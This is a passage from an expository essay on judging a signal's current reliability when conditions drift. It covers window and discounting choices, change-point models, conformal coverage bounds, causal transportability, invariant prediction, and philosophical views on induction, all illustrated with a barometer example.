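If σ is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong score, the estimate's sampling error is typically σ/√r. Older trials also bring in drift error. A trial i steps back can differ from the present by up to iΔ, and the average of these differences over the window is

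(0 + 1 + … + (r − 1)) Δ / r = (r − 1)Δ/2 ≈ rΔ/2.

The average size of the total error is therefore at most about

B(r) = σ/√r + rΔ/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r^(3/2) = σ/Δ, so the best window is r* = (σ/Δ)^(2/3). Substituting this back gives a bound of 1.5 × (σ²Δ)^(1/3).

A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With that value and a drift of 0.0001 per trial, the best window is 5,000^(2/3), or about 290 trials, and the bound is 4.4 percentage points.

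| Latest trials used | Sampling error (points) | Drift error, at most (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 290 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 15.9 |

Choosing a window half or twice the best length raises the bound only to about 5 points, so moderate mistakes matter little. But under these assumptions, trials older than the window are useless, so a record of a million trials supports no better estimate than one of 290.

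The bound depends on the cube root of the drift rate Δ, so drift has to become eight times slower to halve the error, and a thousand times slower to cut it to a tenth. Slower drift helps only by allowing a longer window, and the sampling error falls with just the square root of the window's length. The same arithmetic applies to collecting data faster. If reliability drifts by one point a month and the analyst sees 100 outcomes a month, Δ is 0.0001. Halving the error would take 800 outcomes a month.

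Mazzetto and Upfal cite a proof that, when the drift per step is bounded, no method of choosing a classifier can beat the cube-root rate in the worst case. A method that reaches this rate can still require too much computation to be practical. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. If random noise flips each training label with the same probability, the algorithms' error exceeds the best achievable by an amount that grows roughly as Δ^(1/3).

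The worst case is a drift that always goes the same way. If the steps are random and have no momentum, as Bansak and colleagues assume, they partly cancel. With independent steps of typical size s, the drift error over a window of r trials is about s√(r/3), and the best window is √3 σ/s. For s = 0.0001, the best window is about 8,700 trials instead of 290, and the typical error is 0.8 points instead of 4.4. Two analysts who agree on how much reliability changes per trial can therefore differ by a factor of thirty on how much of the record to use if they disagree about whether the changes all go the same way.

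These calculations also assume that outcomes keep coming in. If they stopped a year ago, reliability may have drifted by another 12 points since then, assuming 100 trials a month.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which analysts rarely know. Whether a method could do equally well without it was an open problem from 2019 until Mazzetto and Upfal solved it in 2023. For a single signal that is right or wrong at each trial, their algorithm works as follows:

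1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. Compare the share of right answers among the latest r trials with the share among the latest 2r.
3. If the two shares differ by no more than 4S(r), double r and go back to step 2. Here S(r) is an upper bound on the sampling error, and it shrinks at a rate close to 1/√r.
4. If they differ by more, or if the record has fewer than 2r trials, stop and use the latest r.

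Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by a known proportion. It can also add drift error, but no more than the difference between the true averages of the two windows, which the algorithm can estimate from the data. The algorithm never estimates how far either average is from present reliability, which would be impossible because there is only one trial from the present. If the algorithm stops because the shares in the two windows differ too much, reliability was more than S(r) away from its present value at some point in the last 2r trials, unless the sampling error exceeded its bound.

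Their Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

|θ̂ − θ_T| ≤ C × min over r of [ 1/√r + max over t < r of |θ_T − θ_{T−t}| + √(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r) ],

where C is a constant that does not depend on the drift. The first two terms are the sampling error and the largest drift within the window. The third is the price of high confidence, and includes the small extra cost of trying several windows. So the algorithm does about as well, up to the constant, as somebody who knew the drift and chose the window that minimised this bound.

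The theorem assumes that trials are independent, that the sampling error shrinks as 1/√r with known constants, and that the difference between windows is computable. That difference is easy to compute for one signal, but for a family of classifiers the algorithm must find the largest such difference for any classifier in the family, which can be very hard to compute.

Theorem 1 assumes no limit on the drift, but it shows only that the window is nearly as good as possible, not that the signal has any particular reliability. If the link broke five trials ago, the best available window has five trials, and the bound on the error is of the order of 1/√5, which is too large to be useful. The bound also depends on the unknown drift, so a user cannot calculate it.

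The constants matter in practice too. A standard inequality for averages of zeros and ones gives values for S(r). With δ = 0.05, the threshold 4S(r) at r = 1,024 is then 51 percentage points, which is impossible to reach because the two shares can never differ by more than 50. If a signal's reliability fell from 95% to 50%, the algorithm would not usually stop at the break until about 6,700 trials later, although anyone watching would notice the drop within a few dozen. A looser threshold reacts faster but raises more false alarms.

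ADWIN, a widely used change detector, involves the same compromise. It compares two parts of a recent window and signals a change when their error rates differ by more than is likely by chance. In the calibration runs of *When to Retrain* (2026), ADWIN gave no false alarms with its false-alarm tolerance set to 0.002, but at 0.001 it occasionally missed an abrupt change entirely.

Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, removes some of the restrictions on estimating a whole distribution, such as how often an online shop's customers buy each item. The 2023 method needed a fixed list of possible items whose length was known in advance, but a real shop's stock changes. The new algorithm instead estimates the sampling error from the data, so it can handle new items and use a shorter window when a few items account for most purchases.

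*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for estimating a model's present error. The method compares each window of recent data with every shorter one and picks the window with the smallest estimated total error. It also measures the variance from the data, which helps with accurate signals because the scores of a signal that is nearly always right vary little.

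Han and colleagues tested the adaptive method on choosing between models, and compared it with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. One dataset was 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, where prices moved abruptly. The adaptive method's mean squared error was 0.071, close to the 0.069 of the best fixed window (four months), while the two longest windows had errors of 0.091 and 0.095. The other task was to estimate the share of machine-learning papers that concerned deep learning, which changed slowly over 200 weeks. The 64-week window was best, with an excess error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0024 for the adaptive method and 0.0067 for a one-week window. The adaptive method wasn't the best in either comparison, but the 64-period window that was best for the papers did badly on apartment prices. In these tests they dropped one term of their theoretical bound, so the results are for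 a tuned version of the method that lacks the theoretical guarantee.

A window average treats reliability as roughly constant within the window, which wastes data when reliability follows a smooth trend. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets, which break a sequence into patterns at different time scales. The method then discards patterns too weak to distinguish from noise. With the simplest wavelets, its guarantee resembles Mazzetto and Upfal's. Training a classifier this way requires solving one optimisation problem instead of a number that grows with the logarithm of the record's length, but the bound is somewhat weaker.

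Baby and colleagues simulated a smoothly oscillating quantity with a known noise level. Mazzetto and Upfal's method had a mean squared error of about 0.51 at every noise level, while the best wavelet version had errors between 0.007 and 0.13. Baby and colleagues ran Mazzetto and Upfal's method with the constants its theory recommends, which may explain part of the gap. When the quantity jumped between two values and the noise level was unknown, window methods did slightly better than wavelets at some noise levels. On the Dubai sales data, the simplest wavelets had a lower error than the method of Han and colleagues when 1% of the data was available for comparing models (0.072 against 0.079), but a slightly higher one when 5% was available (0.074 against 0.072).

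### Windows, discounting and change-point models

A fixed window gives equal weight to every case inside it and ignores older ones. This suits drift at a known, steady speed. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) simulated agents that had to detect when a different option became the best one, while the options' rewards also fluctuated periodically. A long window avoided mistaking these fluctuations for a real change but was slow to react, while a short window reacted quickly but raised false alarms. When the period of the fluctuations was unknown, no single window both avoided false alarms and reacted quickly. A policy that ran windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 blocks of trials side by side reacted 27% faster on average than one that used only the 64-block window.

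Exponential discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. After each trial, the new estimate is

(1 − a) × old estimate + a × new score,

so a score's weight falls by the same fraction a with every later trial. This assumes that relevance declines at a constant rate. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes the choice of a as a compromise between noise, which grows with √a, and lag behind the drift, which grows with Δ/a. Minimising their sum leads to the cube root again. For the signal with a drift of 0.0001 per trial, the best value of a is about 0.0068. A score then loses half its weight after about 100 further trials, and the error bound is 4.4 points, the same as for the best window.

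The two methods differ more after a break, such as a drop in reliability from 95% to 50%. 100 trials after the drop, the 290-trial window gives an average estimate of 79%, and discounting gives 73%. After 290 trials, the window contains only cases from after the drop, so its estimate averages 50%, while the discounted estimate still averages 56%.

A Bayesian change-point model assumes that nothing changes between breaks and that everything may change at one. The version by Adams and MacKay keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last break. When a new observation arrives, it does the following:

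1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the observation was, given only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies that figure by the run length's previous probability. A share 1 − H of the result goes to a run one step longer, and a share H goes to a new run of length zero.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and predicts the next observation by averaging over all run lengths.

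The window in this model can shrink abruptly. Suppose a break is known to lower reliability from 95% to 50% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each trial. A wrong answer is ten times as likely after the break as before it, so three wrong answers in a row bring the odds of a recent break to about even. A fourth raises them to about eleven to one, and the old record then has little effect on the model's estimate. The model works poorly when reliability drifts slowly, because no single trial marks a break.

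The hazard still has to be supplied, and Adams and MacKay did this by setting the average gap between breaks by hand. They used 250 measurements for the magnetic response of rock in a borehole, 250 trading days for share prices from 1972 to 1975, and 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters.

*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* reports that the best rate of discounting generally rises with the hazard, but falls to near zero when breaks happen at almost every trial. The latest regime then doesn't help predict the next, so the best prediction is the long-run average over many regimes, which takes a long memory to learn.

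### When an earlier regime returns

When earlier conditions return, older cases can be more relevant than newer ones, contrary to what windows and discounting both assume. Suppose a signal is right 95% of the time from October to March and 70% of the time from April to September. On 1 October, its accuracy is 70% over the last six months and 82.5% over the last twelve. Using only the cases from the previous October to March gives the correct figure of 95%, even though those cases are older than the ones from April to September.

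Han and colleagues point out that their method doesn't use seasons or trends, and suggest detecting such patterns so that older data become useful again. Adams and MacKay's model can't reuse older data this way either, because it draws the properties of each new regime independently of all earlier ones. When winter returned, it would detect a change and learn the season's properties from scratch.

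To use the old cases, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the regime has returned. A calendar or a thermometer can provide one before any new outcomes arrive. A match between the latest few outcomes and some earlier period is weaker evidence, because some period in a long and varied record will match a short run by chance. At the river, yesterday's attack gives the parent reason to consult any records of earlier crocodile years instead of those of the recent quiet years.

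### The coverage gap in conformal prediction

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) express the effect of ageing data as an inequality. The ordinary guarantee of conformal prediction requires past and present cases to be exchangeable. When the outcome is a number, the prediction set is a range around the model's prediction. For a target coverage of 90%, the range extends in each direction by a distance that about 90% of past residuals (the distances between predictions and outcomes) fall below.

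The new version gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and uses a weighted percentile of the residuals. Let 1 − α be the target coverage. Let Z be the sequence of all n past cases and the present one, Zⁱ the same sequence with case i and the present case swapped, and R(Z) the list of residuals. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

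and d_TV is total variation distance. The sum is an upper limit on the coverage gap, the shortfall from the target. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes no probabilities, so every distance is zero and so is the gap. A case that differs greatly from the present adds little to the gap if its weight is small.

For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the present case. Barber and colleagues use this to bound the coverage gap when weights decline geometrically, with a case k steps back given weight ρᵏ. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, the gap is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changed abruptly k steps ago and has been constant since, the gap is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, drift reduces coverage by at most two percentage points. An abrupt change reduces it by up to 37 points if it happened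 100 steps ago, and by up to 5 if it happened 300 steps ago.

Faster discounting reduces these losses but uses less of the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the drawback as a smaller effective sample size, which makes the coverage achieved more variable. With ρ = 0.99, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases, and with ρ = 0.9 it is equivalent to 19. Giving every past case a weight of zero removes the gap, but the range then includes every possible number.

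Barber and colleagues tried the method on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted version with ρ = 0.99 covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the observations, the ordinary version covered 89.9%, which shows that the change over time had caused the shortfall. The shortfall was mostly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier than at the beginning or the end. Coverage then recovered without correction as conditions became more like those in the oldest data.

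An analyst can choose every weight in the inequality but can't observe the distances, because each distance depends on the present distribution, and the analyst has only one case from it, whose outcome is still unknown. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) makes the same point about weights chosen using the data, where the distances must be conditional on the weights and can't be computed from a single stream of observations.

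To calculate a number from the inequality, the analyst has to assume a value for something like the drift limit ε or the time since the last break. Barber and colleagues think that rough knowledge, such as knowing that drift is gradual, is often enough to choose sensible weights.

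## Why knowing the cause of a correlation matters

Weights, windows and hazard rates depend on a judgement about how the world changes. Someone who knows why a signal tracks an outcome has better grounds for that judgement, and can sometimes predict, before any forecast has failed, that the signal will stop tracking the outcome.

The needle of a barometer on a veranda falls when the air pressure drops, and a drop in pressure often brings a storm. Suppose outdoor pressure drops on 20% of days, a storm follows 90% of these drops, and storms also come on 5% of the other days. Because the instrument is imperfect, the needle falls on only 90% of the days with a drop, and also on 5% of the others. A storm then follows 75% of the needle's falls.

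The owner now moves the barometer into a pressurised cabin, where a pump controls the air pressure. The needle falls as often as before, but only when the pump slows, which has nothing to do with the weather. A storm follows 22% of its falls, the same as the share of all days with a storm. The barometer still works, and a longer record from the veranda wouldn't have predicted the change. Anyone who knows how barometers work can predict the failure on the day of the move, while someone who has only the record of needle and storms would learn of it only after the forecasts went wrong.

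### Four ways to track an outcome

According to *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023), the variables associated with an outcome in a causal diagram are its causes, its effects, and other effects of its causes. Selection and chance can also produce an association without any of these links.

Outdoor pressure is a signal that causes the outcome. If drops in pressure become more common, the chance of a storm after a drop stays at 90%, provided that whatever made drops more common has no separate effect on storms. This is called covariate shift. The chance changes when the process that turns low pressure into a storm changes. In a region with drier air, for example, the same drop might bring a storm less often.

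The needle's position is an effect of the pressure around the barometer. As a signal of that pressure, it keeps its sensitivity of 90% and its specificity of 95% when pressure drops become more or less common (label shift). The needle still shows the pressure of the surrounding air even after the move to the cabin, though a bent spring would break this link.

The barometer needle and the storm share a cause, the outdoor pressure. Neither affects the other, so pushing the needle down by hand won't bring a storm. The correlation between them can break if the needle stops tracking the outdoor pressure or if the pressure stops being related to storms. As the table shows, this correlation is less stable than the one between pressure and storms.

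| Place | Days with an outdoor pressure drop | Storm after a pressure drop | Storm after a fall of the needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veranda | 20% | 90% | 75% |
| Veranda | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Cabin | 20% | 90% | 22% |
| Cabin | 40% | 90% | 39% |

On the veranda, the figure rises from 75% to 83% when pressure drops become more common, because a smaller share of the needle's falls then happen without a drop in pressure. If the barometer were perfect, both figures would be 90%.

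Selection can make a useless signal look good. Suppose a faulty barometer's needle falls at random on 200 days out of 1,000, and 44 of those days have a storm. The keeper of the logbook forgets to write down 140 of the 156 falls without a storm. Of the 60 falls left in the log, 44 (73%) have a storm, which makes the faulty barometer look almost as good as the working one. New pages by the same keeper will show the same pattern, but it disappears once somebody includes every day in the count. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a simpler example of selection creating dependence. Two coins fall independently, but once a witness reports that at least one shows tails, heads on one implies tails on the other.

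Searching through many signals produces chance matches. If somebody compares 1,000 useless yes-or-no signals with the weather on ten days, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them is right every time. That signal has only a 50% chance of being right on the eleventh day, although nothing in the world has changed. New cases from the same source quickly expose a chance match, but they don't expose the forgetful keeper or warn of the cabin. For the same reason, *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* warns that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the same record, can't reveal a lack of robustness.

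### Autonomous relations and the Lucas critique

The economist Trygve Haavelmo described this problem in 1944. A driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. The driver can use it to drive at a chosen speed, but it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations also hold. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

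He defined a relation's degree of autonomy by the range of possible structures in which it would still hold. He called a relation confluent if it was derived by combining several others. A confluent relation can't have more autonomy than the ones it combines, and usually has less. The rule "when the needle falls, expect a storm" is confluent, because it combines a fact about the instrument, a fact about the weather and the fact that outside air reaches the barometer.

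A relation's autonomy depends on which hypothetical changes it would survive, so a fragile relation can still persist for decades if the changes that would break it don't occur. Haavelmo concluded that nobody can find the autonomous relations by analysing data alone, and that economists must put forward hypotheses about how the economy works.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used economic models. He argued that the equations in these models describe people's best decisions, which depend on the conditions they expect, including government policy. A change of policy will therefore change the equations.

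One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that many economists read as a trade-off. In Lucas's version, firms see the price of their own product before they know the general price level, so they mistake part of any unexpected inflation for higher demand and produce more:

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose the slope k is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2% for decades. Output was then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with zero inflation, which looks like a stable trade-off. But a government that permanently raises inflation to 4% gains no extra output once firms expect 4%. The slope k also falls if the general price level becomes more volatile, because firms then attribute more of each price change to inflation and adjust their output less.

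Lucas accepted that the models of his day made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. But he denied that this success was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Their errors could be large. In one of his calculations, an investment tax credit had about seven times as much effect when firms expected it to be brief as when they expected it to be permanent.

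The argument shows that a policy change can undermine an old relation, but not how often this happens or how much damage it does. Keynesian economists tested whether such shifts in behaviour explained the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s, and doubted that they were the main cause. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, points out that a break in a model's parameters doesn't always change its forecasting performance, which can also change without such a break.

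### Carrying a result to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim developed a formal way to decide what a finding from one population implies about another, a problem they call transportability. They use selection diagrams, which are ordinary causal diagrams with extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the process behind that variable may differ between the two populations. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the process is the same.

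In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has these arrows:

- S → age
- age → treatment
- age → recovery
- treatment → recovery

Hidden factors may also affect both who chooses the treatment and who recovers, so simply comparing treated and untreated people in New York would be misleading.

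No arrow runs from S to recovery, so the diagram assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. Let P refer to Los Angeles and P* to New York, and let do(x) mean that the researchers assign treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The effect in New York is then

P*(recovery | do(x)) = Σ P(recovery | do(x), age) × P*(age), summed over the age groups.

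Suppose 80% of younger people and 50% of older people recover with the treatment. Younger people make up 70% of Los Angeles, so 71% of its population would recover. They make up 40% of New York, so 62% would recover there. The researchers have to measure New York's age distribution, but they don't need to repeat the trial. It also doesn't matter whether New Yorkers are more or less inclined to choose the treatment, because random assignment removes that difference.

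The formula depends on causal assumptions as well as on the data. In a second example, nobody has recorded age, and the researchers know only that language skills differ between the cities. Skill has no effect on recovery but is related to age. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the unadjusted estimate of 71% is correct for New York. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, that estimate may be wrong. The same data fit both explanations, so collecting a larger sample wouldn't show which one is right.

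Sometimes no formula exists. If S points to recovery itself, people of the same age may respond differently in New York, so the trial no longer determines the effect there. The researchers could still learn it by observing New Yorkers if no hidden factors affected both treatment and recovery. If there are such factors, the researchers need to run a new trial in New York. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test that determines, for any selection diagram, whether a formula exists.

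The same reasoning works for the barometer. Outdoor pressure affects both the needle and the storm, and the move changes only the process behind the needle. If the needle provides no further information about storms once the outdoor pressure is known, then

P*(storm | fall) = Σ P(storm | pressure) × P*(pressure | fall), summed over days with and without a drop.

The first factor comes from the old record. The owner can get the second by comparing the needle in the cabin with the outdoor pressure for a while, without waiting for any storms. Only 20% of the needle's falls in the cabin coincide with a drop in outdoor pressure, so the formula gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%.

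Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. If an analyst leaves out a needed arrow from S, the formula can give a precise but wrong answer.

### Finding stable relations by comparing conditions

When nobody knows the causal diagram, a record from several different conditions can supply part of it. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

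1. Divide the record into environments, such as different places, periods or experiments.
2. For every possible set of signals, including the empty set, fit the relation between those signals and the outcome. Test whether the relation and the distribution of its errors are the same in every environment.
3. Discard each set that fails the test at a chosen level, such as 5%.
4. Report only the signals that belong to every remaining set.

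The test wrongly discards the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time. When that set remains, every signal the method reports is a direct cause, because the method reports only signals that belong to every remaining set. So there is at least a 95% chance that the method reports only direct causes. This assumes that the causes produce the outcome in the same way in every environment. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and the signals.

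Suppose the candidate predictors of storms are outdoor pressure and the needle. One environment is the veranda in a season when pressure drops on 20% of days, and the other is the cabin in a season when it drops on 40%. The empty set fails because storms come on 22% of days in the first environment and 39% in the second. The needle alone fails because the chance of a storm after the needle falls is 75% in the first environment and 39% in the second. Outdoor pressure passes, and so does the pair, because the needle adds no information once the pressure is known. Pressure is the only signal in both passing sets, so the method reports it.

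If the owner had moved the barometer without a change of season, storms would have been equally common in both environments. The empty set would then have passed, and the method would have identified no causes. It also identifies none when there is only one environment. Extra environments can let the method identify more causes, but they never remove any it could already identify. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the result can be very cautious when the environments don't disturb enough of the relevant processes.

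Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, using activity measurements for 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 normal samples, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. They looked for genes that affect the activity of other genes, and set aside the experiments that would have revealed the answers. The method identified eight effects that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2% of the time, and the other methods they tested got one or two out of eight right. When they accepted models that fitted less well, the method identified 21 effects, and nine were correct.

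The number of sets doubles with every extra signal, so the full procedure is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed an alternative for such data. Its example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The classifier relies on the green background and fails on pictures of cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in those from another, the difference suggests that the background is not what makes an animal a cow.

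Their method trains a model to extract features from the input and requires that the same final classifier be the best one for those features in every environment. A feature whose relation to the outcome varies between environments should fail this requirement. The exact requirement is hard to compute, so they replaced it with a penalty that grows as the classifier moves away from the best one for each environment.

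They illustrate the idea with a signal X₁ that causes the outcome Y, and a signal X₂ that is an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

For example, X₁ could be a drop in pressure, Y the strength of the wind and X₂ the swing of a shop sign. X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments, but the best prediction from both signals is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ here, because the size of the errors differs between the environments.

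Predictions based only on the cause, X₁, are less accurate as long as X₂ remains reliable. With σ² = 10, the mean squared error is 10 for the rule that uses only X₁ and 0.91 for the rule that uses both signals. But if someone fixes X₂ at zero, the second rule's error rises to about 18, while the first rule's stays at 10. If X₂ can take any value, the second rule's error has no upper limit. Which rule is better depends on how likely such a change is.

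*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) found the same pattern in a simulation of lung cancer. A model that used smoking, diet and lung volume predicted slightly better on data like its training data, but one that used only smoking and diet predicted better in a simulated randomised trial. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) tries to learn when an unstable correlation is worth using, based on traces that a shift leaves in the inputs, such as changes in their variance. Its method would miss a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

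Invariant risk minimisation has proved much less dependable than the idea behind it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the outcome and others have a relation that varies between environments. Even with unlimited data from each environment, a linear version of the method succeeds only if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only the varying features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one.

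For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors nearly satisfy the criterion of invariant risk minimisation and behave almost perfectly in training, but rely on the varying features in a sufficiently different environment. If the correlations reverse there, accuracy is close to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of the method can miss simple invariances, do worse than ordinary training and react strongly to sampling error. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results for several competing methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on Wilds, a demanding benchmark for performance under shift. Most of them did about as well as ordinary training.

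### What a varied record adds

These failures concern attempts to extract stable features automatically. The case for a varied record is simpler and doesn't depend on those attempts succeeding. A record from a single condition measures reliability precisely in that condition, but it doesn't test whether the link holds in others.

Suppose somebody tests a signal in ten conditions, picked at random from all those in which people will use it, and it works in all ten. If it worked in only 74% of conditions, ten successes in a row would happen just 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that it works in at least 74% of conditions. If somebody instead tests it in one randomly chosen condition and it works there, we can say with the same confidence only that it works in at least 5% of conditions, no matter how many cases the test includes. However, spreading 1,000 cases over ten conditions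 instead of one raises the typical sampling error in each from 1 percentage point to 3, for a signal that is right 90% of the time.

This advantage disappears if the analyst doesn't know which case came from which condition. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. The shuffling removed the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

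In practice, nobody tests a signal in conditions picked at random from the future. A barometer might have a good record in fifty harbours, on ships and in mountain villages, but always in outdoor air. We would learn more from a few weeks in the cabin than from another fifty harbours. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes two general reasons a correlation can stay the same in every observed environment. Either no environment disturbs the hidden common cause behind it, or the same camera artefact or labelling convention is present throughout. The paper proposes changing the suspected cause and the suspected distraction separately to see which change affects the relation.

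### Does causal knowledge escape the problem of induction?

Even when we know why a signal works, we need past experience to judge whether it is reliable now. An engineer opens a barometer, finds the metal capsule intact and confirms that outside air reaches it. She concludes that the barometer works today, because a drop in pressure makes the capsule expand and also tends to bring a storm. But she knows both of these facts from experience. Instead of assuming that the needle and storms will continue to go together, she now assumes that metal and air will continue to behave as they have.

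In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that all reasoning from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that this assumption has no rational foundation. Logic can't prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because any argument from experience already depends on it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

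The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that relying on past experience is part of what "reasonable" means, so asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether the law is legal. Wesley Salmon replied that this shows only how people use the word. It gives no reason to think that reasonable predictions will come true.

If Hume is right, the engineer can't certify anything without assumptions. But Hume's argument applies equally to every prediction, so it is no reason to trust the record of needle and storms as much as the engineer's inspection. The engineer's assumptions about metal and air have passed tests in engines, laboratories and many other settings, and the engineer can check today whether air reaches the capsule. The engineer's certificate is still conditional, but its conditions are less likely to fail unnoticed than those needed to rely on the record alone.

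In 1955, Nelson Goodman showed that "the future will resemble the past" isn't a definite claim. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same record therefore supports predicting both that the first emerald examined after that date will be green and that it will be blue. Likewise, every storm in the barometer's record fits the rule "a fall means a storm until the end of this year, and calm weather afterwards".

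An obvious objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on which terms one starts with. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the colours exchanged, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green". Critics reply that the history of a word is no evidence about emeralds. Goodman didn't claim that it was, because he wanted to describe which inductions people accept as valid, and he thought that people justify rules and accepted inferences by adjusting each to fit the other.

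Rules that include a date are sometimes true. For example, "A fall means a storm until Tuesday, and nothing afterwards" is correct if the owner moves the barometer to the cabin on Tuesday. The move is the reason to believe the rule, and we can tell that the move is relevant because we know why the barometer's falls were correlated with storms.

John Norton generalizes this point in his material theory of induction, published in 2003. He argues that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that particular facts about a subject justify inductions about it. For example, if a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can infer that all bismuth does. But a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C don't justify inferring that all wax does, even though the inference has the same form. The bismuth inference is better because samples of an element generally share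 their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

The main objection is that people know these facts by induction too, which requires further facts, and so on without end. Norton replies that the facts support each other in many directions, like the stones in an arch, and that no single principle has to support itself. His critics answer that nothing then supports the facts as a whole. Still, anyone who relies on a record can use the theory by asking which particular facts would make the present like the past and then checking some of them.

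Gerhard Schurz takes a different approach, which he set out at length in 2019. He doesn't try to show that induction is reliable, only that a certain way of using past success is close to the best available. Imagine a person who can see the forecasts of several methods and how well each has done. This person predicts with a weighted average of the forecasts, giving more weight to methods with better records. For a standard version of the scheme, with m methods and n rounds fixed in advance, mathematicians have proved that the person's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds that of the best method by at most

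√(ln m / 2n).

With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.034. The result holds for every possible sequence of events, even one in which nature changes every day. Schurz therefore avoids Hume's circle, because he need not assume that the future resembles the past. He then observes that ordinary induction has so far predicted better than rivals such as clairvoyance, so his scheme gives induction most of the weight.

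A method can be close to the best available and still be unreliable, because the available methods may all be bad. The bound also covers only the average over all the rounds, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. Schurz accepts that he has shown optimality and not reliability, but replies that someone who has to predict can't do better than use the best method available. This is a reason to act on a good record, but it doesn't justify the lower bound on present reliability that certifying a signal requires.

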